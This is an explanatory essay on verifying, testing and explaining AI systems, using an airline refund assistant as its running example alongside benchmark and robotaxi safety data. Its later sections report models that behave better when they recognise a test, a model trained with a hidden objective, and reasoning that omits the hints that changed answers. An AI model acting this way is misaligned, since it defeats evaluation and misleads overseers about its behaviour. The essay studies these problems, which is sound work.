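Verifiers are software and can have faults. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The tool in second place, vibecheck, gave no such answers, although its developers had created it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The tools do not yet have to supply proofs that an independent program can check, but Ladner and colleagues call this requirement a longer-term goal. They also note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. A verifier's result can therefore differ from the running network's behavior on inputs very close to the point where the decision changes.

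### Why robustness is not correctness

Local robustness requires the decision to stay the same but not to be right, so a network that accepts every photo is perfectly robust even though it accepts unreadable receipts.

Ladner and colleagues tested networks trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, classified 83.5% of unaltered test photos correctly. A verifier could prove that the network was correct and robust on 66.0%. Another network of the same type, trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, was correct on 57.2% of unaltered photos and provably correct and robust on 35.5%. An owner who wants protection against larger changes may therefore have to accept more mistakes on unaltered photos.

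Sometimes a small change in the input should change the decision. If a fare is refundable until 24 hours before departure, a refund request made one minute before the deadline should succeed and one made a minute after it should fail. A model that gives both requests the same answer is robust to this change, but one of its answers is wrong.

Verifiers can also prove properties that define the right output. The aircraft properties are of this kind, because engineers can state which advice is acceptable when another aircraft is in a given position. These proofs are more useful than robustness proofs, but they require someone to first write a rule for what counts as the right output.

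### Verification and language

The sentence classifiers in the competition are the most similar to the airline's assistant. One is meant to detect when a user is asking whether she is talking to a robot. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network uses them to classify the sentence. To create a problem, the designers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box containing the numbers for all of them, and asked whether the network classified every point in the box correctly.

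The winner found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these may be points that no real sentence would produce. A proof does not cover a rewording whose numbers lie outside the box. It also does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, so an error in that model could still leave a user's question unrecognised.

Verifying the language model itself is much harder. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible ten-token texts. The paper concludes that practical verification needs a set of inputs structured enough for a verifier to handle many at once.

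Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the inputs such a structure by enclosing the numbers that represent a word and all its synonyms in one region. This covers every combination of synonyms without listing them. But current verifiers cannot follow these regions through a whole language model, so they examined its layers separately. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise proves bounds for individual attention layers, which combine information from different words, in GPT-2. The version of GPT-2 it uses has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGGNet16, so size is not the only obstacle.

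A language model may also have little robustness to prove. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. Newer models may be steadier, but a better verifier would not help with a model that changes its answer in this way. Even a proof that the assistant's next word stays the same would not show that it pays the right refund.

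### Checking the output instead

The airline can check the model's outputs instead of verifying the model itself. This works when a result is easier to check than to find. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but a proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a language model writes the proof, only the checker has to be dependable, because it will reject every invalid attempt, however many the model makes.

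A valid proof can still have a false conclusion if it starts from false premises. Bloomfield and Rushby make this point about automated reasoning programs, some of which can supply certificates that their deductions are valid. For example, a program given the false premise that all fares are refundable could validly prove that an airline owes a refund on a non-refundable ticket.

Type systems offer a simpler check. They assign each value in a program a type, such as a date or an amount of money, and reject operations that use a value of the wrong type. If the assistant put a booking reference where the payment order needs an amount, a type check would reject the order. It would not detect that the assistant had written $3,200 instead of $320, since both are amounts of money.

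A stronger check for programs uses contracts, which state what each part of a program requires and what it guarantees. *ConVer* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes the contracts and a conventional verifier checks them. On 11 difficult programs, the system succeeded on seven with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on six with each of two other models. Its developers had also succeeded on seven by configuring it manually. The main limit was the quality of the contracts. A contract can also guarantee too little. For example, a verifier could prove that a refund program always returns a positive number, but the number could still be wrong.

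The assistant's refunds suit this approach well because the airline can state the main rule exactly. The payment tool may pay an amount *a* on a booking only if

*a* > 0 and *a* + *r* ≤ *p*

where *p* is what the customer paid and *r* is what the airline has already refunded. For a $320 ticket, a first order for $320 passes because 320 + 0 ≤ 320. A repeat of the same order fails because 320 + 320 is more than 320. Further rules can check the fare conditions and the payment card. Programmers can prove that the tool enforces these rules whatever the assistant writes, provided that it handles orders on the same booking one at a time. The tool then serves as one of the guards that check the assistant while it runs.

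An order can satisfy all these rules and still be wrong, for example when the customer only asked how much she would get back if she cancelled. The airline could add a button for her to confirm the cancellation and have the payment tool require that confirmation. Judging the quality of the assistant's advice would still require other evidence.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from individual outputs to everything an AI system does that could cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three components:

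- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

For the assistant's refunds, the world model could describe the booking database, the payment network and the actions customers and clerks can take. The specification could forbid cancelling a ticket without its owner's confirmation. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of actions leads to such a cancellation, even when a clerk changes the booking at the same time.

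The main objection is that nobody can supply the world model or the specification for an open-ended task. A guarantee that the assistant gets stranded passengers home, for example, would need a world model that covers visa rules, weather and strikes, as well as a specification of an acceptable journey for every passenger. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the approach among its research aims but says that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build.

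*The Singapore Consensus* also describes a related approach, in which an AI system turns part of what it has learned into a conventional program that a verifier can check. It gives the analogy of a physicist who could write down a method she had discovered for steering a rocket, but not how she recognises her mother. The assistant's refund rules can be written down in the same way, but its judgement about which hotel would suit an elderly passenger probably can't.

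*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* answers part of the objection by saying that a world model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on how people use the system. To guarantee that the assistant never spends more than $1,000 on a passenger, the airline needs a model of payments but not of the weather. Where the world is uncertain, developers can build in cautious assumptions that cover more possibilities than will occur, or use several models and give each a probability.

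This reply is convincing for limits on spending and access, but much less so for whether a passenger gets home safely. Cautious assumptions can also make the verifier too strict. Under the assumption that a passenger may miss any connection shorter than three hours, it will reject many journeys that would have gone well, and some passengers will spend a night at the airport unnecessarily. If the model omits a new visa rule, for example, the proof remains valid for the model, but the passenger may still be turned away at the border.

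## Validation: what tests and field use can show

A proof about a system covers only the conditions that someone specified. Validation uses tests before release and records of failures afterwards to check whether the system meets people's needs in real use.

To find out whether its assistant meets the limit of 1 wrong action per 1,000 requests, the airline needs test requests that resemble those customers will send, in the same proportions. Engineers call this expected mix the operational profile. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the profile must be accurate, testers must select from it at random, the test environment must reproduce the real one, and the method of grading each result must be correct. An employee who invents 3,000 questions is not selecting at random. He will probably write clear questions about situations he knows, whereas real customers mistype their booking references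 and ask two things at once. A random sample of last year's requests would be better, provided that next year's customers want similar things.

### How many tests the airline needs

The chance that *n* independent test requests all go right is again (1 − *q*)^*n*, where *q* is the chance of a wrong action on each. The 95% upper limit on *q* is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

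(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that *q* is at most 1 in 1,000, the airline therefore needs about 3,000 representative requests without a failure. If it allows for one failure, the condition becomes

(1 − *q*)^*n* + *nq*(1 − *q*)^(*n*−1) = 0.05

and the number rises to about 4,750. With two failures it is about 6,300.

The airline has to choose one of these plans before it starts. If it plans 3,000 tests but is willing to extend the run to 4,750 after one failure, an assistant exactly at the limit would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A good assistant can also fail the test. One that makes a mistake once in 3,000 requests, a third of the allowed rate, has only a 37% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a mistake.

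The result holds only for the operating conditions of the test. On an ordinary day, 5% of requests concern refunds, so a sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them. If the assistant handles all 150 correctly, the test puts an upper bound of about 3/150, or 2%, on its error rate for refunds. During a storm, when 60% of requests concern refunds, an assistant with a 2% error rate would make 12 mistakes per 1,000 requests on refunds alone. The airline has to sample requests from stormy days to support a claim about how the assistant performs in storms.

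*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* also recommends concentrating tests where failures are most likely or most severe, for example by injecting errors or making tools fail. Such stress tests find faults efficiently, but the share an assistant fails is not its failure rate in ordinary use. Testers can try to estimate that rate by weighting the stress-test results. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* does this for self-driving cars, using 118 selected cases in place of billions of miles of driving. The accuracy of the estimated accident rate depends on whether the weights reflect real traffic.

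### Failures too rare to test for

Ordinary testing can support a limit of 1 in 1,000, but it cannot support the aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Suppose a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nobody knows anything else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the chance of another *m* hours without failure is

*n*/(*n* + *m*)

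A system that has run for some time without failure has a 50–50 chance of running for the same time again without failure. Even a 50–50 chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. Showing with 95% confidence that the system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take three times as much testing.

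The airline has a similar difficulty with large refunds. To show by testing that unapproved refunds above $500 occur at most once in 10 million requests, it would need about 30 million test requests with no such refund, which is 30 years of its normal traffic.

### Prior confidence in a design

Aircraft makers reach their targets by combining tests with a thorough understanding of the design, which gives them reason to believe that the system has few or no faults. Bayesian inference combines this kind of prior belief, expressed as a probability, with the test results.

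Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The analyst considers every complete set of probabilities that agrees with this belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable result. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that which set is least favourable depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim.

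Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and it runs for *n* hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another 10*n* hours without failing is

(0.95 + 0.05*x*^11) / (0.95 + 0.05*x*)

where *x* is the chance that a faulty version would have survived the first *n* hours. Nobody knows *x*, so the analyst uses the value that makes the result smallest, which is about 0.78. The chance is still 96%. Without the prior belief, the earlier formula gives 1/11, or about 9%. This is the basis of Bloomfield and Rushby's tenfold figure: with 95% prior confidence, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* hours without failure likely.

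This result depends far more on the engineers' prior belief than on the tests. The chance was already at least 95% before anyone ran the system. If the engineers had been 50% confident, the same tests would have raised the guaranteed chance to only about 60%.

### Bootstrapping and Koopman's objection

Bootstrapping reduces the testing needed even further by making a claim about one period at a time. All the aircraft of one type may eventually fly for a billion hours, but the few in service in the first year might fly for 100,000. By the tenfold figure, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to support confidence in that year. Each year's record then supports a claim about the next, when more aircraft are flying. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes the same procedure in steps of six months. It reports that the Airbus A320 series had made over 62 million flights,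 while flight tests before certification might provide only about a thousand.

Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience. As the 9% figure shows, without grounds for prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing would leave a large chance of failure in the next 100,000 hours, and the first passengers would in effect be test subjects. Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, but points out that early users still face greater risk than later ones.

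Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the estimated risk is higher at first. They consider this ethical because the risk is low enough from the start, and experience then reduces the estimate further. Their reply works only if the prior confidence is well founded. If engineers were too confident, early passengers face a greater risk than estimated.

### Why learned models rarely earn that confidence

Engineers cannot trace a language model's decisions through its design and already know that it makes mistakes, so they cannot claim 95% confidence that it has no faults. They could instead claim that its failure rate is probably below some limit, but high scores on other tests would be weak evidence for this because they raise the same doubts about sampling and grading. An earlier model's good record may not apply to a new one, and each update requires retesting.

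Old evidence also becomes less valuable when operating conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example for self-driving vehicles that starts with 80% confidence that a required limit is met. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, and further old evidence adds very little. The calculation requires an assumption about how the old and new conditions compare.

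Most of these calculations assume that test results are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines an assessor who doubts this. As failure-free tests accumulate, the assessor's conservative confidence rises and then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures can begin to suggest that the tests resemble one another. For example, if the airline's 3,000 requests were 30 questions reworded 100 times each, a run without failures would be weak evidence about the other questions customers ask.

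The airline can use prior confidence for its payment tool, a small conventional program whose rules programmers can verify. It can rely on direct testing for the language model, where checking a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes only a few thousand requests.

### Tests that contain mistakes

In 3,000 tests, a grader that wrongly fails 1% of correct answers would report about 30 false failures, while an assistant at the airline's limit would make only about 3 real mistakes. If the grader instead misses half of all mistakes, 3,000 tests with no reported failures support a limit of only 1 in 500.

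Published tests can be much worse than this. The Princeton study left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, in which researchers at Amazon had found faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compares results on all 50 tasks with results on the remaining 26. Agents were significantly more accurate on the 26, and their confidence ratings matched their results better. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

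*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes an error in the successor test, τ²-bench. A customer asked an agent to cancel two reservations and then tell her the total cost of her other upcoming flights. Those cost $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The automatic grader required the number 1,628, which included the cost of reservations she had asked to cancel, so it marked the agent wrong.

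Grading can also be too lenient. *Veritas* (2026) identifies 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench in which the correct solution makes no change to the database, so the grader cannot distinguish an agent that handled the customer properly from one that did nothing. Some tasks also fail because of the test environment. In the *Veritas* researchers' setup, the official solutions to 22 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, failed the tasks' own tests. OpenAI's audits in 2026 also found faults in coding benchmarks.

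*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares two manual reviews of τ-bench's airline tasks with reviews by two language models. For each failed run, the models read the transcript, policy and answer key and judged whether the agent or the test was at fault. They did not review runs that passed, so this procedure would miss runs that passed only because the grading was too lenient. The airline should have staff check a random sample of passed runs as well.

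Evaluators should check a test's tasks before using them. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a customer-service test with emotional users, reviewed all 580 of its tasks by hand and found 101 that needed correction. A person also attempted selected tasks that every model had failed, which showed that those tasks were possible.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. The airline's test bookings might all belong to invented customers with similar names, and the dates might be in the past. If these signs make the assistant more careful, its results will be better in the test than in use.

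Running more tests of the same kind would not solve this. Suppose the assistant recognises 80% of the test requests as tests and makes no mistakes on them, however it behaves in ordinary use. Only 600 of the 3,000 tests then provide evidence about ordinary use, and a run without errors shows that the error rate is at most about 3/600, or 1 in 200. The airline cannot easily correct for this because it does not know which requests the assistant recognised.

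A better approach is to make tests hard to distinguish from use. For a month, the assistant could draft decisions on live requests while clerks made the real ones, and staff could then grade a random sample of the drafts. This method also solves most of the sampling problem, but it does not test what happens after a payment goes through, because the drafts have no effect. If a test is public, an agent with web access may look up the answers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends generating new variations of tasks instead of keeping a fixed set.

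### Counting failures in use

Once in service, the assistant handles real requests, but the airline still has to find its mistakes. Complaints are a biased record of them because a customer who receives too much money is unlikely to report it. Staff can grade a random sample of completed requests and apply the same 3/*n* rule as before release.

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which they could have occurred. For the assistant, exposure could be measured in requests or payment orders. If its mistakes double while its requests triple, it has become more reliable. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared counts of self-driving car incidents with incidents per million miles. The counts rose slightly and the rate fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. The rate is rough because it used mileage from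 California alone but incidents from several places.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* analyses 479 disengagements, events in which a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is not a crash. The analysis models the number of events for a company in month *t* as random, with an average of

e^(*α* + *βt*) × miles driven

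The slope *β* measures how the rate per mile changes from month to month, and a negative slope indicates improvement.

| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Clear trend after allowing for extra variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | No |

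Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate, because it drove much further than the others. Its rate also seemed to be improving. The slope was −0.021, almost two standard errors below zero (the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.011).

That standard error came from a Poisson model, in which the variance of monthly counts equals their average. Waymo's counts had about twice that variance (a factor of 2.03), perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or the company changed its routes or fleet. To allow for this, the analysis multiplies the standard error by √2.03, which gives 0.016. The 95% range for the slope then runs from about −0.052 to +0.010, or from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise. Waymo's apparent trend is therefore indistinguishable from no change, and the paper recommends continuing to monitor rather than claiming progress.

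Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of danger. A human driver usually decides when to take over, so the count misses hazards the driver does not notice and may include unnecessary takeovers. The airline would have the same problem if it measured the assistant's mistakes by counting the cases its clerks take over.

### Robotaxis and human drivers

Crashes are a more direct measure of harm. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and compares Waymo's rates with human benchmarks for 11 types of crash. The website Human Progress reports reductions of 96% for intersection crashes with reported injuries, 92% for crashes with pedestrians and 82% for those with cyclists. The mileage figures come from Waymo.

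*Rise of the machines*, a more recent, independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reaches a similar conclusion but is still a preprint. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

To make the comparison fair, Teoh and colleagues had to decide which crashes to count. Federal rules required companies to report even trivial contacts, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, read the remaining 736 reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. These judgements were subjective, but at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case,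 or all three had to settle it in discussion.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study excluded freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them at the time.

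The federal data can mislead in other ways. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed away, compared with 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was. Operators tow cars that cannot resume automated driving, even if the damage is minor, so towing is a poor measure of severity. Injury rates are also hard to compare because more than half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, against 66% of those involving human drivers. Excluding empty cars raised the first figure to 44%. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so a lower injury rate does not by itself show that the car drives better.

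Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Claims for property damage were 88% lower than for the overall driving population, and claims for bodily injury were 92% lower. They were 86% and 90% lower, respectively, than for recent human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.

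Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers on the roads they used, but they don't yet cover enough miles to compare deaths. The federal data contained no fatal crashes of automated vehicles during the IIHS study, but 50 million miles without one gives an upper limit of 3 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, or 60 per billion. The American average for human drivers is slightly more than 10 per billion. Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, by this method alone, that its rate is no higher than 10 per billion.

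The results do not apply to other companies' cars either, and most companies do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

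### Warning indicators and failure reporting

Serious failures are too rare to give timely warning, so owners also monitor more frequent events that may precede them. Bloomfield and Rushby call these measurements safety performance indicators. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests tracking tool errors, unusual sequences of actions, changes in the inputs, and how often a system abstains or staff override it.

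The orders that the airline's guard blocks already provide a useful indicator. If the assistant orders 50 wrong refunds a year and the guard stops 49, staff can learn almost nothing about trends from the one wrong payment, but they can confirm about four correctly blocked orders a month. If they find 12 in one month, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce that many only about once in 1,000 months. The airline has to decide how large a rise should trigger an investigation, since a low threshold causes more false alarms and a high one delays the discovery of real problems.

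Commercial aviation combines such monitoring with prompt reporting and investigation of all incidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration can order airlines to correct a fault or, in extreme cases, ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect. IIHS considers the US system for automated cars inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion, partly because companies must report crashes but not mileage.

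An organisation can run its own version, called a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. For each failure, the airline would record what happened, how serious it was, which versions of the model and tools were running, what caused it and what staff changed. It would also record how many requests the assistant handled under each version. Gaps in these records weaken later claims. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that assessors who know two failures occurred, but not which kinds, must assume the least favourable combination to keep their estimate conservative.

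The records also help staff judge whether a repair worked. If a fault caused one wrong payment in 10,000 requests, the airline needs about 30,000 requests without that failure to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. At a million requests a year, this takes 11 days, but it would take three years for a fault that appeared once in a million requests.

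## Explainability: what explanations add to the evidence

The airline's failure records show how often its assistant pays a wrong refund, but they may not show why. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a particular output, or of how it works in general. People want explanations for at least four purposes, and an explanation must meet different requirements for each.

| Use | Example | What the explanation needs |
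|---|---|---|
| Judging one output | A clerk decides whether to approve a $700 refund | To help her tell a right decision from a wrong one with less work than deciding the case herself |
| Finding a fault | An engineer asks why the assistant refunded a non-refundable fare | The real cause, so that removing it stops the failure |
| Giving reasons | A customer asks why she got a voucher and not cash | The grounds for the decision, in terms she can dispute or act on |
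| Supporting a claim about future behaviour | An auditor asks whether the assistant will follow the fare rules next year | The real cause, and grounds to think it also governs cases nobody has examined |

An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the output. The engineer and the auditor need faithfulness, but the clerk can often do without it. If the assistant cites a clause in the fare conditions, she can look it up, however the model reached its answer. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that in some applications a decision and its explanation are valid as long as they pass an independent check against the policy.

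Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving people affected by a decision counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the outcome. In their example, a lender declines a loan but would have approved it if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. They warn that such explanations can be manipulated. The lender can test its explanation by rerunning the application with the higher income.

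### Models simple enough to read

Some models need no separate explanation. Suppose the airline scores refund requests for the risk of fraud and sends any request that scores 50 or more to a clerk. The whole model is a table:

| New account | Payment card changed this week | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 20 |
| No | Yes | 30 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 |

The model computes a score from two facts, whether the account is new and whether the card has changed. The explanation is the model itself, so it cannot be unfaithful. Anyone can see that a request goes to a clerk only when both are true.

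People can miss a problem even in a readable model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a model trained without data on race may use a substitute, such as a postal code. A reader would see the postal code but might not realise that it stood for race. Models also become unreadable as they grow. With 20 yes-or-no facts, the table would have more than a million rows.

### Feature attributions

A common way to explain models too large to read is to give each input feature a share of the credit for the output. The features may be facts about a customer, words in a message or pixels in an image. Shapley values, from game theory, are shares calculated by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes to the output.

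Take the request that scored 80. If *v* is the score with only the listed features present, the shares for the new account (*A*) and the changed card (*C*) are

*φ_A* = ½[*v*(*A*) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(*A*,*C*) − *v*(*C*)] = ½(20 − 10) + ½(80 − 30) = 30

*φ_C* = ½[*v*(*C*) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(*A*,*C*) − *v*(*A*)] = ½(30 − 10) + ½(80 − 20) = 40

The shares add up to 70, the difference between this request's score and the starting score of 10. The same request from an old account would score 30, but a clerk who reads "new account: 30 points" may conclude that it would score 50 and still need review. The two features together add 40 points more than the sum of what each adds alone, and the method splits those 40 points equally between them.

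The shares also depend on which customer is used for comparison. If that customer has an old account and a changed card, the new account gets 50 points and the card gets none. Both sets of shares are correct, each for its own comparison.

Testers can check an attribution by removing the features it ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes more than when they remove other features at random. But a message with its key words missing is unlike the model's normal input, and the output may change for that reason. Testers can also scramble the model's weights, which should change any explanation that depends on what the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods for highlighting parts of an image produced much the same picture after scrambling.

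### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She reasons that an explanation added afterwards cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then equal that model and nobody would need the original. She also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised facts. In one of her examples, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts.

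An incomplete explanation can be good enough for a particular purpose. An engineer, for example, needs to know only the part of the cause that she can repair. But someone still has to show that the omitted part does not matter for that purpose, which is difficult when the model is opaque.

Another reply is that no one can write a short list of rules for interpreting a customer's rambling complaint or a photographed hotel receipt. Rudin's argument is strongest for tables of facts and weaker for language. The airline can apply it to part of the system by using readable rules to decide who is owed a refund and the language model to identify what the customer is asking for.

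There is little evidence on whether people make better decisions with readable models. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, notes that most of the experiments he reviewed used explanations added afterwards, so he could not compare these with readable models.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this text reads like a person thinking aloud, readers can easily take it for a record of what caused the answer.

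Researchers test this by giving a model a known reason to change its answer and checking whether its reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young analysed the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the answer suggested by a written hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. As a second measure, a program searched for telltale keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

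| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

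As judged by Claude, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. Claude's judgements and the keyword search disagree most about the professor hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor and then claims to reach the same answer independently would pass a keyword search, but a judge looking for reliance on the hint could reject it. The exact percentages therefore depend as much on the measure as on the models. Some answers may also have switched by chance, since each model answered each question only once without a hint.

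The wording of the hints matters too. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the explanations left out a hint that had apparently changed the answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. Its experiments used small models, with three to eight billion parameters. The objection is reasonable, because any short account leaves out some causes, but it doesn't help an auditor if the omitted cause is the one that matters. Suppose a customer falsely claims that a clerk promised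 her a refund, and the assistant pays it but discusses only the fare conditions in its reasoning. Even if every sentence in the reasoning influenced the decision, the auditor would not learn that customers can get refunds by lying about a promise.

A more direct test is to change the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. The airline could change $320 to $230 in the assistant's reasoning and see whether the payment order changes. If it doesn't, the written sum does not determine the payment.

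Customers usually see only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning passages but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but they may have left out the hint simply because the instructions asked them only to select an answer. Either way, customers may not find the grounds for a decision in the assistant's reply.

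### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes as it works (its activations). They record activations for many inputs and look for patterns that correspond to a concept, such as "this customer is angry". Finding a pattern shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, they suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Even if it does, the concept may describe the pattern only roughly. Bloomfield and Rushby cite work that found internal features corresponding to human concepts, and more recent work that found significant differences between people's concepts and those of language models.

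Developers have begun to use these methods before release. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described internal patterns associated with recognising that a situation was a test. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This suggested that the ordinary results were somewhat too favourable because the model had recognised the tests, a problem that behavioural tests alone could not easily have revealed.

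*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) reports a test of such methods on a model deliberately trained to pursue a hidden aim. Four teams were asked to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so the exercise does not isolate the value of looking inside the model.

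In both cases, the methods helped people find problems or question other evidence. Neither produced a failure rate, and a search that finds no harmful pattern may have missed one. An airline that rents its model cannot run such a search, so it has to rely on the developer's report.

### What explanations do to people's decisions

Blincoe, Luczak-Roesch and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centric Literature on Trust for SfTI Veracity Spearhead*, note that people often propose explanations as a way to improve trust in AI. Greater trust helps users only if they also get better at catching the AI system's mistakes. Researchers measure the failure to catch these mistakes, called overreliance, as the share of the system's wrong suggestions that people accept.

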